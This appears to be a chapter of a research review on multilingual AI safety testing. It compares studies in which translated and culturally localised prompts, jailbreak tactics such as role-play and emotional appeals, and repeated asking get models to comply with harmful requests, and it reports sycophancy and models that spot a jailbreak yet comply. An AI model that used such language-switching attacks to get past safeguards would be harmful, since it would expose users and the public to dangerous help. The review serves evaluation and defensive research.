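Even tests of the same model can produce very different results. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same model gave unsafe answers to between 7% and 11% of requests in each of five languages, including Yoruba.

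*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) suggests an explanation. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama 3.3 70B and the multilingual model Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt. But low measured harm in Yoruba often meant only that a model had not understood the question. Such answers contain no refusals, so a grader who looks for refusals may record near-total failure, while one who looks for usable harmful content may find very little and record a fairly safe model. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two Llama results also come from different prompts and grading methods.

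*A Translational Note* compares its overall rate of 35 unsafe answers to 375 non-English requests (about 9%) with the 79% from 2023, and says the drop is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is weak because the 79% allowed four attempts per request and came from a different model and different prompts. In Bengali, which both tests included, the failure rates were similar, at 13% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. The English sample is also small. Llama gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but a model with a true failure rate of almost 5% could do the same by chance.

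Researchers can check for incomprehension directly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models access to software tools and sent them requests in seven languages. It then checked whether the Lao and Haitian Creole answers in which a model had not used a tool were real refusals. All of these answers from the four closed models were refusals, as were over 96% of those from two open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5% of the Lao answers and 54.1% of the Haitian Creole ones were refusals. Incomprehension seems to distort tests of small models much more than tests of large ones. A better grasp of a language also does not have to weaken safeguards. In the Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all the languages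 well and rarely gave harmful help in any of them.

A test made up only of harmful prompts can also miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in all the languages, but it also refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

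### Why safeguards weaken

The oldest explanation is that models learn to help in more languages than they learn to refuse in. Developers train a model on text in many languages, then teach it to decline harmful requests with examples that are mostly in English. Yong and colleagues called the resulting failure "mismatched generalization". On this account, the danger is greatest in languages that a model knows well enough to give useful help but in which it has seen few refusals. GPT-4's results fit this account, since it engaged with far more requests in Zulu than in Guarani, a language it handled badly. If the account is right, better language skills could make a model less safe in Guarani until its safety training in the language improves too.

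The studies Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed broadly support this. One traced unsafe answers to uneven language coverage in the original training data and found that models also follow ordinary instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. Another found that training a finished model on a new language can weaken its safeguards, even when the new material is harmless. A company that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore remove some protection unintentionally.

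Further support comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tested six open models in 38 languages and avoided the problem of garbled answers by not asking the models to write anything. For each prompt the researchers prepared one reply that endorsed the user's opinion and one that disagreed or declined. They then calculated which reply the model considered more likely, using the score

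S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y is the prepared reply, and t₁ to t_N are its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The score is the average log-probability per token, so a long reply does not lose merely because it is long. If the endorsing reply scores higher, the prompt counts as a case of sycophancy.

All six models were more sycophantic in five languages that are almost absent from the usual training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 showed almost no gap between high-resource languages and a middle group, including Hindi and Tamil, that their developers had specifically trained them for. This suggests that the gap comes from training coverage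 rather than from the languages themselves.

Dangerous topics got no extra protection. For Qwen 2.5, the gap was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral ones. In the least-covered languages, several models preferred the endorsing reply over 70% of the time on safety-critical topics. A model that chose at random because it understood nothing would do so about half the time, so incomprehension alone is unlikely to explain this. Still, a preference between two prepared texts doesn't show what the model would have written itself.

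The same paper found that sycophancy rises with the number of tokens a model needs per word. Words in poorly covered languages break into many small pieces, which may make it harder for the model to connect them with what it learned about safety. But these languages also have less training text, so the splitting may be partly a symptom of poor coverage.

### Weak links inside the model

Other research looks at how a model processes a prompt before answering. At each stage of processing, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. Subtracting the average point for harmless prompts from the average point for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that this direction is universal across the languages it covers, which are those in which the safeguards already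 work.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at languages where they may not. They calculated the directions for English and for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction reappears in each:

retained share = (r_English · r_L) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Here r_L is the direction for language L and · denotes the dot product. Suppose there are only two dimensions, the English direction is (10, 0), and the direction for L is (1, 5). The retained share is then 10/100, or 10%. The model clearly represents harmful and harmless prompts in L differently, but mostly along a line that has little to do with refusal in English.

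In the three models for which Oppong and colleagues give full figures, the share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. It was about 1% for Hausa in Qwen2.5 and negative for Amharic in Llama, which means harmful prompts pointed slightly away from the English refusal direction. The researchers also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture, and the rewritten versions pointed almost exactly the same way as the literal translations. Cultural content was therefore not the main obstacle in these models, though it may matter elsewhere. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) measures the effect of cultural content in security prompts for Korea.

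These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and describe internal representations rather than answers, so a model might still refuse in Hausa through a mechanism that this measure does not detect. Behavioural results for a somewhat larger model make the weak-link explanation more plausible. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian, but Tajik is just as close to Persian and benefited little, perhaps because it uses a different script. As with Yoruba, some of the compliant answers may be too confused to be useful.

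### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Any single failure could come from a lax model, a language that all models find difficult, or one badly translated prompt. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tries to separate these causes using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the "students" are 61 configurations, each a model from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek family with a particular setting for how much its answers vary. Each configuration answered the 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses.

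The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- α is how sharply a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.
- θ is the model's general robustness.
- δ is the adjustment to that robustness for one model in one language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
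- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds for every model and prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after the other terms have accounted for what they can.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1, θ = 2 and every other parameter is zero. The probability of a safe answer is then σ(2), or 0.88. Translating the prompt into a language with γ = 0.3, where this prompt has τ = 1.2, lowers the probability to σ(2 − 1.5) = σ(0.5), or 0.62. The language alone would have lowered it only to 0.85, so most of the drop is specific to this prompt. A developer who saw only the fall from 0.88 to 0.62 might retrain the model for the whole language when they should first check the prompt's translation.

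The data alone cannot determine γ and τ, because raising a language's γ by 0.5 and lowering all its τ values by 0.5 leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 40 prompts that behave much alike in all languages as fixed points, and assumed that most other values of τ are close to zero unless the answers show otherwise. The results also depend somewhat on the choice of English as the reference. When they refitted the model with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ shared about 55 prompts on average. This is far more than chance would produce, but it leaves a good deal of uncertainty about any individual prompt.

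The model predicts well for a language left out of its fitting, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a developer whose models were left out, it did slightly worse than a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language, so knowing how other companies' models behave can't replace testing a new one.

### What translation errors explain

MultiJail has more faults than its users had assumed. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable problems, together 11% of the sample. Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme τ. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a grader may still mark the answer as a failure to refuse. Of the 315 English prompts,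 45 were harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card. Refusing such a question wrongly counts as evidence that a model is safe.

Bad translation explains individual outliers much better than it explains the general pattern. Across all prompts, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language as a whole would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These prompts were more often about physical matters such as theft and weapons than about abstract ones such as discrimination.

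Native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. Zhang and colleagues treat the mismatch as only a plausible contributing cause, and that caution seems right for such a small sample.

### Models that are least safe in English

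Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern, often with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. Most models appear several times with different settings, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 models. The usual pattern therefore has clear exceptions, but the result does not show that a third of all models reverse it.

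Grok's better results outside English could have been another case of a model not understanding the question. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to separate Grok's genuinely safe answers from those that showed incomprehension, which made up only 2.2%. Correcting for these changed failure rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained 6 to 9 points higher than in every low-resource language. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations concerned. Typically, the English answer complied in detail, while the answer in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

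The reversal appeared again in XSafety, a test set with different prompts and translations, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, so a quirk of MultiJail is unlikely to be the cause. However, eight GPT configurations joined the group that did worst in English and eight Grok configurations left it, so whether English is a model's weakest language depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism, but they suggest that the families' developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

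Across ten repetitions of each prompt, models also gave more variable answers in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and fulfilling it on the next. A test that collects only one answer per prompt can easily make this variation look like a stable property of the language. The variation also matters for security, because an attacker who is refused can ask again.

### Reading the results together

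These studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Migone counts only prompts that go from safe to unsafe when the language changes, whereas Zhang and colleagues count failures in every language and compare the totals. A model can have a high failure rate by Migone's metric and still be less safe in English overall, if enough prompts go from unsafe to safe. Both results make it hard to predict a model's behaviour in Bengali from its English score. The English score overestimated safety in low-resource languages for most of the models tested but underestimated it for some, and one can't tell from the score alone which kind of model one has.

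The evidence is stronger for past models than for current ones. OpenAI replaced GPT-4 long ago, and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all have successors. The governments' joint test in ten languages also used older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues name, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, come from smaller or faster product lines rather than the top of their developers' ranges.

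*AIR-BENCH Live* has more recent results, but in only four languages. Grok 4.3 and the two models with perfect scores did as well on the English prompts as on the full set, so Grok 4.3 does not show the strong reversal seen in earlier Grok models. DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 were still slightly safer on the full set than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop from English to the full set, 0.12. Large developers can evidently close the gap in some languages, but a perfect score in four languages is little evidence of how a model would do in the 78 that Migone tested.

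Older results also stay useful longer for open models than for closed ones. When a company withdraws a closed model, its weaknesses no longer affect users. But anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 8B can keep running it, and small models like it appeal to organisations with little money for computing, including many that serve speakers of low-resource languages.

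## Translating a test and rebuilding it for another country

Most of the tests described so far gave models the same prompts in several languages, but an agency in Seoul may also want to know how a model handles the scams and insults that Koreans encounter. Its testers can translate an English test literally, transcreate it by replacing its people, institutions and laws with Korean ones, or have Koreans write new prompts.

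The choice is a trade-off between comparability and local fit. A literal translation keeps the request the same everywhere, so if the translation and grading are sound, a difference between two countries' scores reflects the model. However, the request may be for something that nobody in the second country would want, or that is legal there, like the T.S. Eliot poem in Canada. Koreans who wrote their own prompts would think of fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum housing deposit that many Korean tenants pay. But if Koreans and Spaniards each write their own test, a higher failure rate in Korea may only mean that the Korean testers wrote harder prompts. Transcreation lies between these two approaches, and its results are comparable only to the extent that the requests are.

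*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test, put comparability first. Its researchers started mainly from a Chinese test, manually removed the sentences tied to Chinese culture, and had professional translators put 200 prompts for each safety issue into nine other languages. Because some of the remaining sentences might not be harmful in another culture, the researchers asked the translators to modify them where necessary.

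Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LinguaSafe* that a lack of diverse data limits existing multilingual tests. Their own test has 45,000 entries and combines translated, transcreated and locally written prompts under one hazard taxonomy. The shared taxonomy lets a reader compare, for example, results on hate speech in two languages, but the comparison is only fair if both languages have a similar mix of the three kinds of prompt.

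### How a localised prompt differs from the original

In one example from *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026), the English prompt asks for an article disparaging black people in New York as lazy. A language model turns this prompt into a template with slots for the target, place and insult, then fills them with material from local news, laws and online forums. The target becomes people from the Gyeongsang region, disparaged as violent, in the Korean version, people from Kansai, disparaged as loud and rude, in the Japanese version, and Vietnamese people, disparaged as dishonest, in the Khmer version.

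All of these prompts ask a model to disparage a group. A model's training data probably contains many more examples of racism against black Americans than of prejudice against people from Gyeongsang. The model may therefore fail to recognize the Korean prejudice, and a test for Korea ought to reveal that. But many people would also find it less serious to call Kansai people loud than to call black people lazy. If a model complies more often with the Japanese version, it may have failed to recognize a local prejudice, or the request may have been milder.

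Adapting a prompt can also change its intent. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English jailbreak test for seven African languages. One original prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version asks which tactics schools use to cheat in two of Uganda's national exams, a question a journalist might also ask. The researchers acknowledge that the adapted prompts are not directly equivalent to the originals.

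*TukaBench* also has 343 new prompts. People in Nigeria wrote them in English, and native speakers then translated them and adapted them to their own countries. Before translation, the researchers discarded the prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. If the new prompts had a higher success rate than the translated ones, this selection would therefore explain part of the difference, whatever the effect of local content.

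The adapted prompts got the fewest refusals, but fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. GPT-3.5 refused 56.3% of harmful prompts in English and 17.8% in the African languages, yet its share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%. Its share of deflections, Akinode and colleagues' term for answers that neither refuse nor help, rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave harmful answers more often in the African languages (32.6%) than in English (13.9%).

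Localisation may matter even when the overall score stays the same. *How I Aligned Your Model* replaced generic details in its prompts with local ones in twelve languages. The attack success rate hardly changed, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Of the requests that succeeded in only one version, about 45% succeeded in the local one. Some of this mismatch would probably arise between any two wordings of a prompt. Still, a developer who fixed only the failures found with generic prompts would leave others in place.

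### Varying the language and the country separately

Localising a test usually changes both the language of a prompt and the country it is set in. *ROK-FORTRESS* separates these two changes. Researchers at Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with Korea's AI Safety Institute. Its 1,235 tasks cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information.

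The 565 tasks that do not depend on a particular country each come in English and Korean. The other 670 mention specific places, people or institutions, and each comes in four versions, with an American or Korean setting in either language. For example, Groom Lake, an American test site, becomes Korea's Anheung Test Site. Native Korean speakers with experience in cultural adaptation chose the replacements and translated the results back into English to check that the intent was unchanged. They were not allowed to use AI tools to write prompts.

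Each harmful prompt also has a harmless partner with similar keywords, which the researchers use to measure over-refusal.

Graders check each answer to a harmful prompt against one to seven yes-or-no criteria written for that prompt. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how dangerous the information would be. The risk score of an answer is

r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer contains the harmful content that the criterion describes and 0 if it does not. A safe refusal scores 0. If a prompt has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets only the most serious one, its score is 3/6, or 0.5. The model's overall score is the average of r over all tasks, multiplied by 100, so a higher score means more harmful output.

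Suppose a model gets these invented scores on the four versions:

| | American setting | Korean setting | Context drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Korean | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Language drop | 10 | 7 | |

Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting and by 7 in the Korean one. This 3-point difference is the interaction between language and setting. Testers who had only the 10-point language drop and the 4-point context drop in English might add them and predict a score of 26 for the fully Korean version, but the true score is 29. The context drop is 4 points in English and 1 in Korean, an average of 2.5. *ROK-FORTRESS* defines the context drop as this average, but its results section describes the comparison in English alone, which would be 4 here. It isn't clear whether the published context figures are averages or English-only drops.

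### Less harmful output in Korean

The researchers expected Korean details to get past safeguards designed around Western examples and produce more harmful answers. Instead, most of the 14 models they tested gave less harmful answers in Korean. On the tasks that do not depend on a country, 12 models scored lower in Korean than in English. On the country-specific tasks, 13 scored lower in Korean with the American setting and 12 with the Korean setting. The language drop averaged about 10 points and the context drop about 4. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that many configurations failed most often in English.

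Individual models varied widely around these averages. Mistral Large 3 had a language drop of 28 points, while Qwen 3 did not score lower in Korean in any of the three comparisons. Overall scores ranged from 6 to 51, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. The interaction was clearly different from zero only for K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, two Korean models whose language drops were 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting. The other two Korean models showed no clear interaction.

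The harmful prompts used jailbreak tactics such as role-play, disguised wording and emotional appeals. When the researchers removed these tactics, leaving plain requests of one or two sentences, models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the language drop shrank to 0.9 points. The 0.9-point figure averages opposite effects. The five closed models complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, while all five general-purpose open models complied more often, by an average of 6.0.

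The 10-point and 0.9-point drops are on different scales, because the researchers measured severity-weighted harm in one experiment and the share of requests fulfilled in the other. The reversal of the effect for the open models is more informative than the size of the drops, because a change of scale cannot easily explain a reversal.

### Why Korean answers were less harmful

One explanation is that the jailbreaks worked less well after translation. Red-teamers had refined them over many attempts against American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. A jailbreak can depend on precise wording, pacing or a cultural detail, which translation may lose even if the request stays the same. The results for the open models fit this explanation well, since those models were no longer safer in Korean once the jailbreaks were removed. The explanation also limits what a security agency can conclude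 from the lower Korean scores, because an attacker in Korea could refine jailbreaks in Korean.

The researchers also suggest that models are generally more cautious in Korean. Refusal rates were about 7 points higher in Korean, and for harmless prompts they were sometimes roughly double the English rate. Some of the apparent safety therefore comes from caution that also leads models to refuse Korean users' legitimate questions. But refusals cannot explain the whole drop. When the researchers excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean.

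Where models showed their reasoning, the researchers compared versions of the same task that had led to different outcomes. In about a third of these cases, a model identified the jailbreak in its reasoning but complied anyway. This was more common when the Korean version produced the safer outcome (36.8% of cases) than when it produced the less safe one (20.5%). The researchers infer that models more reliably resist a jailbreak they have identified when the task is in Korean, but caution that such comparisons do not establish a cause.

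The graders may simply have missed more harm in Korean. Three language models voted on every criterion, and the researchers tested all 2,024 possible panels from a pool of 24 model configurations against human labels. The best panel depended on the version of the prompt. For the English originals, it was Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and o4-mini. For the fully Korean version, it was GPT-5.2 and two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open.

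The panel that did best on the English originals scored 0.88 there but 0.75 on the fully Korean version, using the F1 measure, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Some decline is to be expected, because the best of 2,024 panels was partly lucky on the sample used to select it. The researchers eventually used one panel for all versions, with F1 values between 0.78 and 0.86. When people graded a sample of 97 tasks instead, all five models checked were still less harmful in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. The direction of the language effect therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

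### Studies that found the opposite

*CAGE* (Kim, Lim et al., 2026) introduced the slot method that produced the insults about Gyeongsang and Kansai, and compared it with simpler ways of making Korean prompts. Against Llama 3.1 8B, literal translations of plain requests had an attack success rate of 28.2%. Fixed templates with Korean names reached 31.9%, versions that GPT-4.1 adapted from its own knowledge reached 32.4%, and the slot method's prompts, built from Korean laws, news and forums, reached 43.8%. Against Gemma 2, the templates and GPT-4.1's adaptations did worse than literal translation, so mentioning Korea is not enough to make an attack more successful.

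The researchers attribute much of the increase to gaps in models' knowledge of Korean culture. As evidence, they report that Llama gave unsafe answers to 8.6% of detailed English prompts set in the United States or other Western countries and 43.8% of detailed Korean prompts set in Korea. This 35-point gap combines the effects of language and setting, which *ROK-FORTRESS* separates, because the comparison has no English prompts set in Korea and no Korean prompts set in the United States. The 28.2% rate for literal translations suggests that much of the gap comes from the Korean language, though those prompts did not exactly match the English ones.

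*CAGE* also reports that culture made almost no difference to EXAONE 3.5, a model specialised in Korean, which gave unsafe answers to 21.9% of the detailed English prompts and 23.1% of the detailed Korean ones. For literal Korean translations, the rate was 11.9%. Localisation therefore seems to have little effect on the model when compared with the detailed English prompts, but to roughly double the rate of unsafe answers when compared with the literal translations.

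The later study by Choi, Lim and Kim avoids part of this problem by comparing translated and localised prompts within the same language. The three work at the same company as most of the CAGE researchers. They wrote 500 prompts of each kind in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer and tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Localised prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of model and language, by 9.3 points on average. Translated prompts did better in some categories, such as false information in Korean, where they led by 15.5 points.

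In Japanese, the translated prompts were a weak baseline. GPT-4.1 rated how well each prompt fitted its harm category on a scale from 0 to 5. The Japanese translations scored 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, while the localised versions scored over 4 for both. These two categories also had the largest increases in attack success in Japanese. Some of the apparent cultural effect may therefore come from prompts that asked for the harm more clearly. That explanation works less well for Korean and Khmer, where most translations fitted their categories well and localisation still raised success rates by about 9 points.

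*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The attack success rate rose from 29.4% on an English test to 38.2% on a culturally adapted Korean version, but that comparison again changes both the language and the content. In a narrower comparison, the paper tested one model on the one-sixth of the prompts that had cultural elements to adapt, using a plain Korean translation and an adapted Korean version of each. The rate was only 2.7 points higher with the adapted versions (40.1%) than with the plain translations (37.4%).

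The researchers also built new prompts around Korean social issues and history, such as false claims that North Korea was involved in the May 18 Democratic Uprising. GPT-5 nano did best on the adapted English prompts, while the Korean model HyperCLOVA X Think did best on the new Korean ones, with an attack success rate of 10.4% and a refusal rate of 51.0%. The researchers do not attribute this difference to culture, because the topics, images and question formats also differ between the two sets of prompts.

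### Which differences in design matter

| | *ROK-FORTRESS* | *CAGE* | *KSAFE-MM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 closed, open and Korean models, mostly large | Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main comparison | 12 image-capable models, mostly open |
| Subject | National security and public safety | 12 broad harm categories | 11 broad harm categories |
| Localisation | People replaced names, places and institutions | A language model rewrote details using Korean sources | Language models adapted prompts and images, and built new ones on Korean topics |
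| Attacks | Jailbreaks refined on American models, then plain requests | Plain requests, and programs that search for a jailbreak | Plain requests and ten jailbreak styles |
| Score | Harm weighted by severity | Share of unsafe answers | Share of unsafe answers |
| Result for Korean versions | Mostly less harmful, except for open models given plain requests | More unsafe answers | More unsafe answers |

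The type of model and the origin of the jailbreak probably explain much of the disagreement. When *ROK-FORTRESS* used plain requests, its open models became less safe in Korean, as expected from CAGE's results with small open models. CAGE also found higher success rates for localised prompts when it used jailbreaks, but its attack programs searched for wordings that worked on the localised prompts, so translation could not have weakened those wordings.

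The depth of localisation may also matter. A model that knows nothing about Anheung can still recognise a request for military secrets, but it may need to know how *jeonse* works to recognise a fraud based on it. If so, rewriting scenarios would be more effective than replacing names. No study has yet varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The agency in Seoul would do well to test the model it plans to use, since results for a large closed model are a poor guide to a small open one.

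Careful localisation is expensive to extend to more languages and cultures. *ROK-FORTRESS* covers one pair of languages because each pair needs extensive expert work, and Choi, Lim and Kim note that even their largely automated method requires costly expert review for every new culture. A fixed collection of local material also goes out of date as new scams and slurs appear.

### Robustness and cultural awareness in ten countries

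Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *XL-SafetyBench* by having language models draft most of the material and native speakers select from it. This let them cover ten countries, each with one language: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The test has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 everyday scenarios per country, for a total of 5,500 cases. Half of the harm subcategories are the same everywhere, and half are specific to a country, such as *jeonse* fraud in South Korea. Prompts in the shared subcategories also include local details, so one about phishing might name a local bank.

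The everyday scenarios test whether a model identifies a cultural problem that the user has not asked about. In one from Türkiye, the user mentions a plan to throw away bread as a minor detail of a larger task. Many people there consider throwing away bread disrespectful. The cultural awareness score is the share of relevant answers that point out the problem.

The researchers tested ten leading international models and 27 local models built for particular countries. Among the international models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 2.8%, and Mistral Large 3 the highest, 98.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best cultural awareness, 76.1%, but gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of the jailbreak prompts. Models that resisted jailbreaks also tended to be more culturally aware, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and awareness. Among the seven closed models, however, the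 correlation was only −0.27, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Because a single safety score would hide such differences, the researchers recommend reporting jailbreak resistance and cultural awareness separately.

The international models recognised 83.2% of the problems involving taboos when a short question focused on them, but only 49.9% when they were details in a larger task. A quiz about customs would therefore overestimate how well a model keeps users from accidentally offending someone.

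Comparisons between countries are much less reliable than comparisons between models within one country. The average attack success rate for the international models was 57.0% in the Emirates and 34.5% in the United States, but the two countries had different prompts. A program rewrote each request until it worked against a set of other models, and the attacks for the Emirates may have turned out stronger. Because each country was tested in only one language, the test also cannot separate the effect of Arabic from that of Emirati content. Within a country, every model received the same prompts, although the choice of models used to develop the attacks may have favoured some of the tested models over others.

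Several local models seemed safe because they failed to engage with the request. *XL-SafetyBench* counts irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals, and local models with lower attack success rates tended to give more such answers (a correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is arithmetical, because unsafe answers, proper refusals and irrelevant answers add up to 100%. A model that gives unsafe answers 90% of the time can give irrelevant ones at most 10% of the time. The individual results are more convincing, since four of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35% gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals.

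Most local models also scored below 15% on cultural awareness, and several scored zero, so training on a country's language did not by itself teach them its customs. The French model CroissantLLM had a much lower attack success rate in France than GPT-5.4 (8.0% versus 52.9%), but this is weak evidence that it is safer. CroissantLLM scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, and the researchers excluded 100 of its 450 answers to jailbreak prompts because of technical faults.

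## Joint tests by government institutes, and how the answers were graded

Research groups and companies ran most of the tests described so far, each with its own prompts and graders, so their results are hard to combine. Members of the International Network have instead translated one shared set of prompts into their own languages, given it to the same models and had native speakers check the answers. These exercises are one of the few sources of evidence on how grading works outside English.

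| | Pilot | Ten-language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | First findings February 2025, full report June 2025 | Run in 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | One large closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed |
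| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | One LLM judge, checked by people | Two LLM judges, checked by people |

### A pilot about method

The pilot was a trial of cooperation between institutes and did not test safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes three benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a test of general ability in 14 languages.

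Even in English, the three institutes got different scores for the same model. On the mathematics problems, Singapore first reported 89.9%, while the United States reported 96.4% and the United Kingdom 94.8%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final number from the model's text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mainly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. Many reported gaps between languages are no larger than this 9-point gap between teams.

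Only the American institute ran the multilingual benchmark. Llama scored highest in English and far lower in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples with each question were in English, even when the question was in Yoruba. The members concluded that future tests should include examples in each language, which would require native speakers.

### The ten-language test

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the first findings in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In their summary, Vij and colleagues name only Singapore as leader, but Japan's institute writes in its chapter that it led the multilingual part with Singapore.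 The full report leaves out the cybersecurity tests that the United Kingdom ran.

The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, mostly by correcting machine translations. A full set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not endorse or enable harm. When a person and the LLM judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

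On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English, but a gap of that size can mean a large difference in how often answers are unacceptable. For example, if 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 78% in another language, speakers of the other language get an unacceptable answer more than twice as often.

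Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers in this category only about half the time. Japan's institute also ran the test itself and found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Korea's institute looked at 127 cases in which the models had given substantively different answers in Korean and English. In 98 of them the attack succeeded only in Korean, and in the other 29 it succeeded only in English.

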